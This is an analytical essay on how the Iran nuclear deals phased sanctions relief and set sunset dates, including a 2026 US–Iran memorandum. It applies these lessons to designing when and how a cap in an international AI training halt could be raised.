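The United States, whose sanctions hurt Iran most, could also restore them most easily, and one person could do it by not renewing the waivers. This protected Washington against Iranian cheating, but it also made the relief worth less to Iran from the start. A company that saw a one-in-five chance each year of the waivers lapsing would put the chance of five undisturbed years at about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Few boards would approve a refinery on those terms, though they might well approve a contract for next month's oil.

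### Instalments under the 2013 interim deal

The interim agreement of November 2013 had used a different method. It took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months and mainly gave Iran access to $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, which sanctions had frozen in foreign banks. Iran received the money in eight payments between 1 February and 20 July 2014, six of $550 million and two of $450 million.

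Iran had to dilute half of its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20% to no more than 5%, and convert the other half to oxide, which centrifuges cannot process. Uranium enriched to nearly 20% is much closer to weapons grade than reactor fuel is. Iran would receive the first of the two smaller payments in March, once the IAEA confirmed that it had diluted half of the material due for dilution, and the second in April, when it had finished. The last payment depended on Iran having met all its commitments. The other payments followed the calendar as long as Iran kept to the agreement.

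Oil exports stayed at about one million barrels a day, and Iran gained some trade in petrochemicals, gold and car parts. The White House valued the package at about $7 billion over six months and estimated that Iran would lose about $30 billion in oil sales over the same period because the main sanctions remained. The negotiators twice missed the deadline for a final agreement and extended the interim one. Iran received $2.8 billion for the four months of the first extension and then $700 million a month until June 2015. By then it had received nearly $12 billion in instalments.

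Small payments limited the damage either side could do. If Iran had stopped diluting in February 2014, it would have forfeited $450 million within weeks, and Washington would have lost little by then. Iran never had to work for more than a month or two before learning whether the money would come. Each payment that arrived gave both governments evidence that the other would keep its commitments.

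Paying in instalments also had drawbacks. Every extension reopened bargaining over the amount and gave opponents in Congress another occasion to propose new sanctions. Because the sums were fixed, they paid for imports but gave foreign companies no reason to invest. And $550 million a month could buy a pause in enrichment but could hardly have persuaded Iran to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and fill a reactor vessel with concrete. Concessions that are expensive and hard to undo call for a large payment, which Iran received in January 2016. The parties could then no longer test each other in small steps, but they had already done so for two years.

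### What had arrived by May 2018

Oil recovered fast. Other benefits were smaller or came late, and Iran had counted on some of them most.

| Measure | Before relief | After relief |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports (OPEC) | 1.1 million barrels a day in 2015 | 2.1 million in 2017 |
| Economic growth (IMF; the Iranian year starts in March) | −1.6% in 2015/16 | 12.5% in 2016/17, then about 4% |
| Foreign direct investment (UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body) | $2.1 billion in 2015 | $5.0 billion in 2017 |
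| New airliners for Iran Air | None | 200 ordered, 11 delivered by May 2018 |

Exports doubled because the wells, pipelines and buyers already existed. Iran needed customers who could pay and ships that could get insurance, and the January relief made both possible. Low oil prices reduced the gain, with Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaging about $44 a barrel in 2016, compared with more than $110 in 2012.

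Oil accounted for most of the 12.5% growth. The rest of the economy, where most Iranians work, grew by about 3.3%. The recovery of lost oil output was a one-time gain, and growth fell to a little over 4% the following year.

Iran also regained access to its reserves abroad, but the US and Iranian governments disagreed about their size. Jack Lew, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress in 2015 that Iran held more than $100 billion overseas but could use only about half, because the rest was tied up in Chinese projects and bad loans. Valiollah Seif, governor of Iran's central bank, put the sum released in January 2016 at $32 billion. Critics of the deal in Washington usually quoted the larger total, while Iranian officials usually quoted the smaller one. Even $32 billion was nearly three times what Iran had received in instalments over the previous two years.

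Foreign investment more than doubled from a very low base, but it only returned to about its 2012 level. President Hassan Rouhani had said that Iran needed $30 billion to $50 billion a year. In the largest Western energy contract, the French oil company Total agreed in July 2017 to lead a $4.8 billion project in the South Pars gas field. By May 2018, Total had spent less than €40 million.

Sanctions relief allowed Iran to buy airliners, but few arrived. Iran Air, the state airline, ordered 100 planes from Airbus, 80 from Boeing and 20 from ATR, a Franco-Italian maker of turboprops. Even the European planes needed American licences because they contained American parts. The US Treasury issued the first licences in September 2016, eight months after Implementation Day. By the time the United States left the deal, Airbus had delivered three planes, ATR eight and Boeing none. Factory schedules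 explain part of the shortfall, since manufacturers cannot build 200 airliners in two years. Financing was the greater difficulty because few banks would lend for the purchases.

#### How much the sanctions had cost

Judging the relief requires an estimate of how much the sanctions had shrunk Iran's economy. In a 2017 article in *Economics Letters*, Orkideh Gharehgozli built a "synthetic Iran", a weighted average of other countries whose economies had behaved like Iran's before the sanctions tightened in 2011. By 2014 the real economy was more than 17% smaller than the synthetic one. If sanctions caused the whole gap, the rebound of 2016/17 recovered a large part of it. But Iran also reformed its fuel and food subsidies and mismanaged its currency in those years, and the method cannot separate the effects of these from those of the sanctions.

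*Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy Using Newspaper Coverage* (2023), by Dario Laudati and Hashem Pesaran, measures the intensity of sanctions from 1989 to 2019 by counting newspaper reports of sanctions being imposed or eased. It estimates that without sanctions Iran's economy would have grown by an average of 4% to 5% a year, compared with the actual 3%. The count is an indirect measure, since newspapers may lose interest in sanctions that are still doing harm. If the estimate is roughly right, though, ending every sanction would have added one or two percentage points to annual growth. That would make a large difference over twenty years, but voters would hardly notice it in two, and Rouhani had promised them quick results.

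### Why the banks stayed away

Foreign companies could legally deal with Iran, but many could not find a bank to handle the money. This was largely because the deal left in place the ordinary US embargo, which still bound American banks. Foreign banks usually settle dollar payments through a bank in New York, so a German bank could finance a sale to Iran in euros but risked a penalty if it routed even one payment in dollars for the sale through New York.

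A footnote to *Annex II* allowed foreign banks to work with Iranian banks that had customers on the US sanctions list, provided the foreign banks took no part in those customers' transactions. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces that also runs much of the country's business, remained on the list and often held its interests through other companies, so a foreign bank would have had to find out who controlled each Iranian firm.

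Banks had recent reasons for caution. In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed to pay nearly $9 billion in American penalties for handling payments involving Sudan, Iran and Cuba. In May 2016 John Kerry, the US secretary of state, met European bankers in London to reassure them about doing business with Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, who had previously run the Treasury's sanctions campaign against Iran, answered in *The Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing new business there.

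Total faced the same problem in May 2018, when it announced that it would leave Iran's South Pars gas field unless it received an American waiver. US banks took part in more than 90% of its financing operations, and American shareholders owned more than 30% of the company. Profits from a single field could not outweigh that exposure.

### Iran's complaint and the American reply

In April 2016, three months after the relief began, Seif told Bloomberg that Iran had gained "almost nothing". Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said that Washington had lifted sanctions on paper while frightening banks away in practice. Iranian officials cited a clause in the deal in which the United States and the EU promised to avoid policies specifically intended to harm the normalisation of trade with Iran. Their case grew stronger in July 2017, when the White House said that Trump had urged other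 leaders at the G20 summit to stop doing business with Iran.

The Obama administration replied that it had done everything the deal required and more. Kerry and Lew had travelled to explain the rules, and the Treasury had published guidance for foreign banks. The administration had never offered access to the American financial system. In its view, the banks had other reasons to stay away, including the poor condition of Iran's own banks, corruption, missile tests and weak controls on money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards on money laundering, kept Iran on its blacklist, although it suspended its call for countermeasures in June 2016.

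The Obama administration had the stronger argument on the wording, because the United States waived statutes, ended orders and removed names from the sanctions lists as it had promised. But Iran's obligations were physical results that inspectors could measure, such as 300 kg of uranium or 5,060 centrifuges, while the obligations owed to Iran were legal acts. The deal assigned the IAEA to count centrifuges but assigned nobody to count bank accounts or loans. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, but the commission's working group on sanctions could not order a private bank to open an account.

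The deal could have promised a specific result, such as a set volume of oil revenue that Iran could spend abroad each quarter. Governments would have resisted, because they would have been responsible for the decisions of banks they do not control. They could have accepted a smaller duty, such as setting up a state-backed payment channel before the first relief date. Europe began building one only after the United States had left the deal.

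### The June 2026 memorandum

The United States and Iran tried phased relief again in 2026, during a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports from 13 April. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum of understanding that Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. The *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (Iran Watch, 2026) has fourteen points and allows 60 days, extendable by agreement, to negotiate a final deal.

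| What the United States would release | When | In exchange for |
|---|---|---|
| Naval blockade | Over 30 days | Commercial traffic through Hormuz, in proportion to the ships that returned |
| Sanctions on Iranian oil sales | Immediately, by waiver | Signature |
| Frozen Iranian funds | Under a procedure still to be negotiated | Not stated in the text |
| All other sanctions, including UN measures | On a schedule in the final deal | A nuclear settlement, with Iran at least diluting its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision |
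| A reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion | In the final deal | The final deal |

The blockade clause was the most carefully graduated. Relief would rise with the number of ships, which anyone with satellite tracking data could count. Neither side had to finish its concession before the other began its own.

The nuclear terms were much looser than in 2015. Iran only had to keep its programme as it was until a final deal. Under the thirteenth point, negotiations on the remaining issues would start once the parties had begun to carry out the clauses on the ceasefire, the blockade, the strait, the oil waivers and the frozen funds. Iran would therefore receive oil revenue before discussing its uranium, the reverse of the order in the 2015 deal.

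#### Sixteen days of oil relief

The US Treasury issued a licence dated 21 June that allowed sales of Iranian oil and payment in dollars, which had not been available to foreign banks after 2016. Steptoe's *US provides temporary Iran sanctions relief* (2026), a law firm's briefing, noted that the licence would expire on 21 August, although the memorandum required the waivers to last until sanctions ended. The briefing also raised a doubt about a 2015 statute that requires the president to submit nuclear agreements with Iran to Congress and can restrict relief during the review. It was unclear whether the administration considered itself bound by the statute.

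DW reported that TankerTrackers, a firm that follows oil shipments, counted 36 million barrels leaving through Hormuz in the days after 15 June, with as much again waiting on tankers. The departures averaged more than 5 million barrels a day, over twice Iran's exports in 2017, so the blockade had probably held up much of that oil.

On 7 July attackers hit three tankers in the strait. Washington blamed Iran and revoked the licence the same day. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, issued the revocation as *General License X1* (2026), which gave traders ten days to wind down existing deals and barred new loading. Payments owed to people on the sanctions list had to go into blocked, interest-bearing accounts in the United States. The law firm Reed Smith wrote in *OFAC revokes Iran General License X* (2026) that the waiver "lasted barely two weeks". Another law firm, Bracewell (2026),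 had advised clients to be cautious because the licence was temporary and the talks were volatile. Oil traders could use a temporary waiver like this one, but it could not have attracted investors.

#### The frozen funds

The two governments never agreed on what the clause about frozen money meant. Before the signing, US officials feared they would lose leverage by releasing funds early, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran says $24b assets row stalls talks* (2026). In the memorandum, the United States promised to make the assets "fully available", and Tehran sought about $24 billion in phases. American officials told reporters that any transfer would be "pay-for-performance".

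The first candidate for release was $6 billion held in Qatar. The money came from Iranian oil sales to South Korea and was moved to restricted accounts in Qatar in 2023 as part of a prisoner exchange. Washington cut off access after the Hamas attack on Israel that October. Pakistan Telegraph's *Iranian President Pezeshkian says USD 6 billion frozen in Qatar*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, described a draft plan to release the money in phases over the 60 days of talks. The phases would depend on the reopening of the strait and progress towards a treaty, and Iran could spend the money only on humanitarian and other unsanctioned goods, mostly American. One US official wanted to see "appropriate behaviour", including cooperation over enriched uranium.

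In 2014 a payment had depended on Iran diluting an amount of uranium that inspectors could measure, whereas Washington alone would judge "appropriate behaviour", with no set measure. On 29 June a US official told reporters that Qatar planned to release the $6 billion for purchases of American food, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The same day Associated Press' *Iran's president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026) quoted US officials as saying that no frozen assets had been released. Two days later an American official denied any agreement to unfreeze funds, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2026). In December Iran was still demanding the release of its assets.

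The memorandum also had no working body to judge violations. Its twelfth point provided for an "executive mechanism" to monitor compliance. The Institute for the Study of War noted that by 1 July the two governments had formed working groups for this purpose, but the groups had not yet met for talks. When the tankers were hit six days later, no agreed body could establish who was responsible or decide whether the attack justified ending the oil relief. Iran and the United States each accused the other of violating the truce. Fighting resumed on 8 July and the blockade on 13 July.

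### Where the talks stand in December 2026

Washington has since withdrawn permissions unrelated to the memorandum. In August and September it suspended licences for academic and sports exchanges, overflights and emergency aircraft repairs, and on 10 September it adopted a policy of refusing new applications by default, according to Libnanews' *Sanctions against Iran* (2026).

Later proposals kept the phases but shortened them. Reuters' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) reported that in late September the two sides discussed reopening the Strait of Hormuz in stages in exchange for ending the blockade, with both wanting to keep leverage. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then described a plan that had been shortened from seven days to two, according to *Araghchi* from Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Tehran. On the first day, the United States would end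 hostilities, lift oil sanctions, release frozen assets and end the blockade. On the second, Iran would reopen the strait and negotiations would begin on issues including the nuclear programme. Araghchi was willing to shorten the process to two hours.

Shorter phases leave less time for one side to take its benefit and refuse to deliver. They do not change who goes first, and Iran still wanted the United States to go first. The concessions would also remain unequal, because Iran could close the strait again in a day and the United States could restore the blockade almost as fast, but money already paid out would be gone. Washington also wants the nuclear programme in the first round of negotiations, while Iran will discuss it only after its conditions are met, according to Arab News' *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US*.

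On 18 November, Trump called the memorandum a "waste of time" and said he preferred to go straight to a contract (World Israel News, *Trump*, 2026). On 1 December, he said the United States no longer sought a deal in any form (the Russian magazine Эксперт, *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*). Qatar said the same day that it was still passing messages between the US and Iranian governments (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). On 4 December, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, ruled out reopening the Strait of Hormuz until Washington met seven conditions, including an end to sanctions and compensation for war damage (Shafaq News, *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

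### Why an AI halt would more likely release too much

Sanctions relief for Iran depended on banks, insurers and aircraft makers, any of which could refuse to deal with it, and Iran complained that it had received little more than permission. A higher cap on training compute would need no such cooperation, because permission is most of what an AI developer lacks. A developer that already had the chips could prepare its data and code during the halt, start training on the day the cap rose, and have a finished model within months.

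The delay in Iran's relief also gave the other parties an accidental safety margin. If the IAEA's certificate had been wrong, much of the investment and nearly all of the aircraft would still have been undelivered a year later, and governments could have stopped them. An AI agreement would not have this margin, so its drafters would have to create one by making each release small. The instalments of 2014 are a better model for this than the single release of 2016. Raising the cap modestly, then pausing to examine the models trained under it, would limit how much extra training one mistaken finding could allow.

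Temporary waivers served Iran badly because investors needed decades of certainty, but a training run takes months. A certifier could license a single run up to a stated amount of compute and let the licence lapse when the run ended, so that no one would have to vote to withdraw it. Developers would reasonably object that they cannot finance data centres on one licence at a time, though they could use the same data centres to run existing models. The Treasury's wind-down rule of July 2026 let traders finish their deals but put some of the proceeds into blocked accounts. Similarly, if a certifier withdrew a licence during a run, the partly trained model could go into sealed storage under joint control instead of staying with the developer. These are inferences from the Iran record, not features of any published AI proposal.

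A country short of chips could still end up in Iran's position. If American export controls kept the best processors out of China during a halt, a higher cap would let American developers train larger models at once, while Chinese developers could use it only slowly and at greater cost. China could then complain, as Iran did, that the relief existed only on paper. Before first raising the cap, the parties would have to decide whether equal treatment meant the same cap for both or the same practical ability to reach it.

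## Lifting limits by date or by condition

Iran's first sanctions relief depended on an inspectors' report, but most of the limits on its nuclear programme were to end on set dates. Such a provision, called a sunset clause, ends a limit whatever has happened by then. The drafters of an AI training halt face the same choice over the cap on training compute. They can have it rise on a set date, after a specified finding, or through some combination of the two.

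### The calendar

The deal's time limits had two start dates. Annex B of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) kept restrictions on Iran's trade in arms, missiles and nuclear goods, with time limits counted from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015. Annex I of the deal limited Iran's nuclear programme, and those limits counted from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016.

| Limit | Length | Planned end |
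|---|---|---|
| UN embargo on major arms; travel ban on listed people | 5 years | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on missile technology; freeze on listed people's and firms' assets | 8 years | October 2023 |
| No stockpiling of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges, two advanced types | 8 years, then loosened in steps | January 2024 |
| UN approval of nuclear-related sales to Iran | 10 years | October 2025 |
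| No more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, at no more than 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment and no nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No extraction of plutonium from spent fuel | 15 years | January 2031 |
| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

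The deal's monitoring was meant to last longer than its limits. Inspectors would have kept counting rotor tubes for five years after Iran became free to enrich uranium to any level, and tracking its uranium ore for ten. Other governments could still have seen Iran expand its program, though they would have lost the right to object.

The deal loosened its centrifuge limits gradually. From January 2024 it allowed Iran to make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 machines a year, but without rotors, the parts that spin, and Iran had to store them under IAEA monitoring. From July 2024 Iran could test up to 30 of each type. It could build complete machines only from January 2026. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this stock would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended. The stored machines could not run until Iran added rotors, and monitoring let the IAEA keep track of them.

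Critics sometimes overstate the schedule. Annex I allowed production of 400 advanced centrifuges a year from 2024, but Kittrie, Stricker and Taleblu (2025) write in *Iran's Nuclear Disarmament*, a monograph from the think tank FDD, that Iran could make, and eventually operate, thousands a year.

#### Duties without an end date

Iran pledged never to seek nuclear weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids. Section T's ban on modelling nuclear explosions and on certain detonators, cameras and neutron sources had no expiry date. Iran also agreed to send spent fuel from the rebuilt Arak reactor abroad for the reactor's lifetime, and to give the IAEA early design information on new plants for as long as Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement lasted.

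The Additional Protocol would have become permanent once Iran's parliament ratified it, but the government had promised only to "seek" ratification on Transition Day. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, according to the Arms Control Association.

Some of the deal's wording was loose. Iran agreed not to extract plutonium for fifteen years and added that it "does not intend" to do so afterward. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, point out that Iran could freely change such intentions. The main text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* forbids work on uranium and plutonium metal, the material of a bomb's core, without giving an end date, but it refers to Annex I, which limits the ban to fifteen years.

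### How breakout time would have fallen

Barack Obama gave the best-known official forecast of Iran's breakout time in April 2015, three months before the negotiators finished the text. In Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015), he put it at two to three months without a deal and at least a year under one. He said that in years 13 to 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges that enrich quickly, and breakout time "would have shrunk almost down to zero".

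The State Department said the same day that Obama had meant a future without a deal, according to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment* (2015). The transcript does not fit that reading well, because a few sentences after the remark Obama conceded that breakout times might be much shorter in years 13 and 14, and added that Washington would by then have "much more insight into their capabilities". That insight would come from years of inspections under the deal. In August, Alabama Public Radio (2015) still presented the remark as a forecast about the agreement as it aged.

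Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units (SWU), and producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 4,000 SWU, according to Chin and Lincy.

Breakout time in years ≈ SWU still needed for one bomb ÷ SWU the centrifuges can do in a year

A breakout time of one year therefore implies a capacity of about 4,000 SWU a year, or 0.8 for each of the 5,060 machines. This estimate ignores the head start from the 300 kg of reactor-grade uranium, so the true capacity could be somewhat lower. From January 2026 Iran could install more and better machines, which would shorten the breakout time by raising capacity. From January 2031 it could also stockpile any amount of uranium at any enrichment level, which would shorten the breakout time further because most of the work could be done in advance.

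It was less clear how fast the divisor would grow. In October 2015 Ayatollah Khamenei told the government to plan for 190,000 SWU a year within fifteen years. Chin and Lincy calculate that this would be enough for about 47 bombs a year, or one every eight days. A strict reading of Annex I puts that target out of reach. At 400 machines a year, Iran would have had 2,800 advanced centrifuges by January 2031, and each would have needed to produce 68 SWU a year, more than eighty times the output of the old ones. Chin and Lincy read the clause more loosely and think that after year ten Iran could build at whatever rate its own plans called for.

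Iran had given those plans to the IAEA but had not published them. In July 2016 the Associated Press reported on a leaked copy, which said that Iran would replace its 5,060 centrifuges with 2,500 to 3,500 better ones starting in year 11. The AP calculated that breakout time would then fall to six months or less.

A breakout time of six months may be enough. Setter and Lifshitz (2025), in *An Israeli point of view*, argue that it would leave time for a diplomatic, economic or military response. They also report that experts disputed whether the deal had ever secured a full year or only ten months. Setter headed the Iran division of Israeli defence intelligence during the 2015 talks, so he is not inclined to trust Tehran.

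Iran's breakout time collapsed sooner than the deal's schedule allowed. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, after the United States had left the deal. In October 2024 William Burns, then director of the CIA, put breakout time at "a week or a little more", as Kittrie and colleagues record.

### Transition Day and the Broader Conclusion

Transition Day would come in October 2023 unless the IAEA reached the Broader Conclusion sooner. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that the state diverted declared nuclear material, which it checks mostly by accounting, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The second finding requires the wider access of the Additional Protocol, and the agency normally draws the conclusion only for states where the protocol is in force. It reviews the conclusion every year and can decline to renew it.

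The process takes years even for states that are not under suspicion. Japan's protocol entered into force in December 1999, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion in 2004. South Korea also waited about four years, and Turkey about eleven. South Africa, which had built nuclear bombs and dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and received the conclusion around 2010. By the end of 2015, the IAEA had drawn the conclusion for 67 of the 121 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol in force.

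Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016. At Japan's pace, it would have received the IAEA's broader conclusion in mid-2020, more than three years before the fixed date, but at Turkey's pace it would have received it several years after that date. The slower pace looks more likely, given the agency's doubts about Parchin and Iran's incomplete answers in 2015. The sequence was also odd, because the IAEA normally wants the protocol in force before it draws the conclusion, yet Iran was to seek ratification only on Transition Day.

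An early IAEA finding would have brought forward the end of UN restrictions as well as the EU and US relief. Each UN restriction was to last five, eight or ten years or until the finding, whichever came first (United Nations, 2017). An early finding would have ended the arms embargo, the missile restrictions and the asset freeze at once. Nuclear-related sales would have required ten working days' notice instead of the Security Council's approval.

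The reward for satisfying the inspectors therefore shrank every year. In 2016 a quick finding could have brought relief forward by several years, but by the end of 2022 it could have done so by less than one year. A government that expected to miss the finding had little reason to open sensitive sites to try to get it. Setter and Lifshitz write that this finding, the Broader Conclusion, was "a mere auxiliary" in the deal.

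### Four ways to combine a date and a condition

Suppose an agreement names year 5 as its date, and a certifier may or may not reach a favourable finding. The table shows the year the limit ends under each rule.

| Rule | Finding in year 3 | Finding in year 8 | No finding | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 5 | 5 | 5 | Whoever wants the limit gone |
| Condition only | 3 | 8 | Never | Whoever wants the limit kept |
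| Earlier of the two | 3 | 5 | 5 | Whoever wants the limit gone |
| Later of the two | 5 | 8 | Never | Whoever wants the limit kept |

The Iran deal used the first three. The 3.67% enrichment ceiling was set to end on a date, the first sanctions relief depended only on a condition, and Transition Day would come on a date or when a condition was met, whichever was earlier.

A limit that ends on a set date, or on a finding of safety if that comes first, can end without any proof of safety. The restricted party can withhold cooperation, leave the certifier's questions unanswered and wait for the date. The second kind of limit rewards good evidence in the first years, but the reward shrinks as the date approaches.

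If lifting a limit requires a finding, with or without a minimum period, delay favours whoever wants to keep the limit. The certifier can prolong it by not deciding, and so can anyone able to block the certifier. How serious this is depends on how the certifier makes decisions. The Broader Conclusion is a judgement by IAEA staff, reported by the Director General, so neither Washington nor Moscow could have vetoed it. A council of governments acting by consensus would give every member a veto. In a halt between the United States and China, a government content with the existing cap could use such a veto to stall for years without arguing that the next model was unsafe.

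The minimum period in a later-of rule leaves time to find flaws in an early certificate before anyone acts on it.

The two rules that require a finding are safer for an AI training halt, because the parties can still raise a cap that has stayed too long but cannot undo a training run. This holds only if the drafters limit the power to stall, as the Iran deal did in its procedure for disputed sites, which gave the Joint Commission seven days to act and let five of its eight members decide. An AI agreement could likewise require the certifier to answer each application within a fixed period and to name, in any refusal, the test that the developer failed. This suggestion is an inference from the Iran text, and it would not prevent a certifier from answering on time but in bad faith.

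### The argument over sunsets

Opponents argued that the sunsets rewarded patience, because Iran could keep its aims and had only to stay within the limits until January 2031. After that, Kittrie and colleagues write, it could enrich as much as it wanted, "even to weapons grade". They also fear that Tehran would outlast an American president. The 2015 UN resolution replaced the open-ended bans on arms and missile trade in earlier resolutions with temporary ones.

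Setter and Lifshitz object that Iran received permanent benefits for temporary concessions, with no mechanism for extending the concessions. They are nearly right about the mechanism. The Joint Commission could recommend changing the length of the UN restrictions at its ministerial meetings, but only by consensus, so Iran would have had to agree to any extension.

The relief could be reversed, since US waivers could lapse and the UN sanctions could return until Termination Day in October 2025. The uranium limits were to run for another five years and three months after that, without the threat of renewed UN sanctions that would have protected them until then. A drafter can avoid this by making the enforcement procedure last at least as long as the longest limit.

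Obama argued that the deal was worth having even if Iran's government never changed. He said that for more than a decade Iran would need a year to make the material for a bomb, instead of two or three months, and that a later president would know more about the programme and have the same options he had. The comparison with having no deal is the strong part of this argument. The claim about options is weaker, because a future president could still order an air strike but would face an Iran with better centrifuges and more money, and would have to rebuild an international sanctions coalition.

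Defenders also say that Iran would not have signed without end dates. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible, because permanent limits on one country are hard to reconcile with the deal's promise to eventually treat Iran like any other state without nuclear weapons. By then the E3/EU+3 would have had fifteen years of inspection data, and the ban on weapons work would have continued. The ban's value depended on inspectors' access, which in turn depended on Iran ratifying the Additional Protocol, and the deal did not guarantee that.

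Setter and Lifshitz propose renewable ten-year terms as a compromise. Iran would receive relief only while it kept the limits, and could earn permanent relief only through the Broader Conclusion. If a term were not renewed, both sides would lose what they had gained, so neither could benefit from waiting for it to expire. This would work poorly for a halt in AI training between rivals, because the benefit to each party is the other's restraint. If a term lapsed, both would be free to race, and neither would lose a separate benefit such as sanctions relief.

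### What the dates did

None of the dates fell before the United States left the deal in May 2018, so the period of full participation shows only the effects of expecting the limits to expire. Trump cited the sunset provisions when he withdrew, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance and the first nuclear limit was not due to loosen for more than five years. The prospect of expiry, even years away, gave opponents a reason to abandon the deal while every limit was still working.

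#### The end of the arms embargo, October 2020

In August 2020 the United States, which had already left the deal, asked the Security Council to extend the arms embargo on Iran. Extension required nine votes and no veto, but only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. China and Russia voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. The embargo expired on 18 October, which required no vote, and Iran issued a fact sheet, available from Iran Watch, that quoted the lapsed paragraphs.

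Kittrie and colleagues link the expiries to Iran's arming of Russia, which received drones after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and missiles after the missile restrictions ended. The sequence fits their argument, but the war would have created the demand anyway, and they acknowledge that Iran violated both embargoes while they were in force. Western governments also held that the drone shipments broke the missile restrictions, which had another year to run. Iran replied that the restrictions covered only items that could contribute to delivery systems for nuclear weapons. The expiry removed one legal objection to the sales, but the evidence does not show that it caused them.

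#### Europe keeps its sanctions, October 2023

The UN measures lapsed on Transition Day even though Iran had been exceeding the nuclear limits for four years. The UN Security Council removed its list of sanctioned people and firms from its website, and Iran's UN mission declared in its *Statement of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) that the missile restrictions had ended.

In September 2023, France, Germany and the United Kingdom announced that they would keep the sanctions due to end on Transition Day, citing Iran's breaches since 2019. The EU followed on 17 October, the day before Transition Day. The three governments said they would reverse the decision if Iran returned to full compliance.

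The difference is in how the drafters worded the two promises. Each UN restriction applied "until the date" eight years after Adoption Day, so it ended without anyone having to act. Under *Annex V*, the EU "will" terminate its provisions, which requires a legal act. The date therefore became a condition, and the EU declined to act. A fixed date protects the restricted party only if it takes effect by itself. An AI agreement could say "the cap is 10^26 FLOP until 1 January 2032 and 10^27 thereafter", or it could say "the parties will raise the cap on 1 January 2032". The second wording gives every party a last chance to refuse, which helps cautious parties but is of little use to a government that signed because of the date.

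The deal's dates for lifting nuclear limits were never tested. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, so the centrifuge cap was no longer in effect when it was due to expire in January 2026.

### Finke's five-year limit

Finke's (2026) workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is the fullest published treatment of how an AI training halt might end. Finke imagines that the NATO states and China have capped training compute, and calls anything that would raise the cap a relaxation condition. Finke's survey of earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, found none that set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly provided for states that wanted to leave early. The survey does not include the Iran deal, though the deal's Broader Conclusion comes close to such a criterion.

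Finke's recommendation has four parts:

- The agreement ends after five years.
- During that time, a new organisation proposes relaxation conditions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
- If the parties cannot agree on the conditions by then, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years, or terminate it.
- Any party may withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

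Finke's proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what limits to adopt. Finke would instead apply the limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be settled by research. This is sensible because nobody can yet write a test that would show the next AI model to be safe. Five years would let the organisation draft one using evidence from the halt.

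Finke does not say what happens if the parties agree on neither conditions nor an extension. Since the agreement is to "end after 5 years", the natural reading is that the cap would then lapse, as it would under a plain sunset clause. A government that wanted to resume large training runs could therefore reject the proposed conditions as too strict, decline the extension and wait. It would not have to show that its next model was safe or announce that it was leaving the agreement.

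More than thirty governments would have to agree to the conditions, and some would have strong reasons not to. Finke assumes that American developers lead Chinese ones by about seven months. A government that expected to win the race after expiry would gain from refusing, and so might one that had caught up during the halt. Finke requires the parties' consent so that the organisation cannot impose conditions that are too lax or too strict. Letting a named subset of signatories approve the conditions would make deadlock less likely, but it would not help if the United States or China refused, because no useful subset could leave either out.

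Finke also notes that developers who expected no renewal would spend the last years before the date preparing to expand, and that the expiry would give lobbyists a date to campaign around. The Iran deal had the same problem with its stock of new centrifuges, and addressed it by withholding the rotors and storing the machines under seal. Because a cap on training compute leaves developers free to buy chips, an AI agreement could require them to register new chips with inspectors and keep the largest clusters split into smaller ones until the cap rose. Finke does not draw this parallel, and chips are harder to hold back than centrifuges because developers also need them to run existing models.

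The opposite default would keep the cap in force until the parties agreed on conditions. This would normally give power to whoever preferred the status quo, but Finke's withdrawal clause limits that power by letting a government that believed others were stalling leave on four months' notice. The government would have to give its reasons publicly, and its rivals would have time to respond. Under the five-year expiry, it could get the same freedom by saying nothing. Some governments might refuse to sign an agreement with no end date, as Iran probably would have. A withdrawal could also end inspections along with the cap, which is a reason to give inspection duties their own, longer term, as the Iran deal did.

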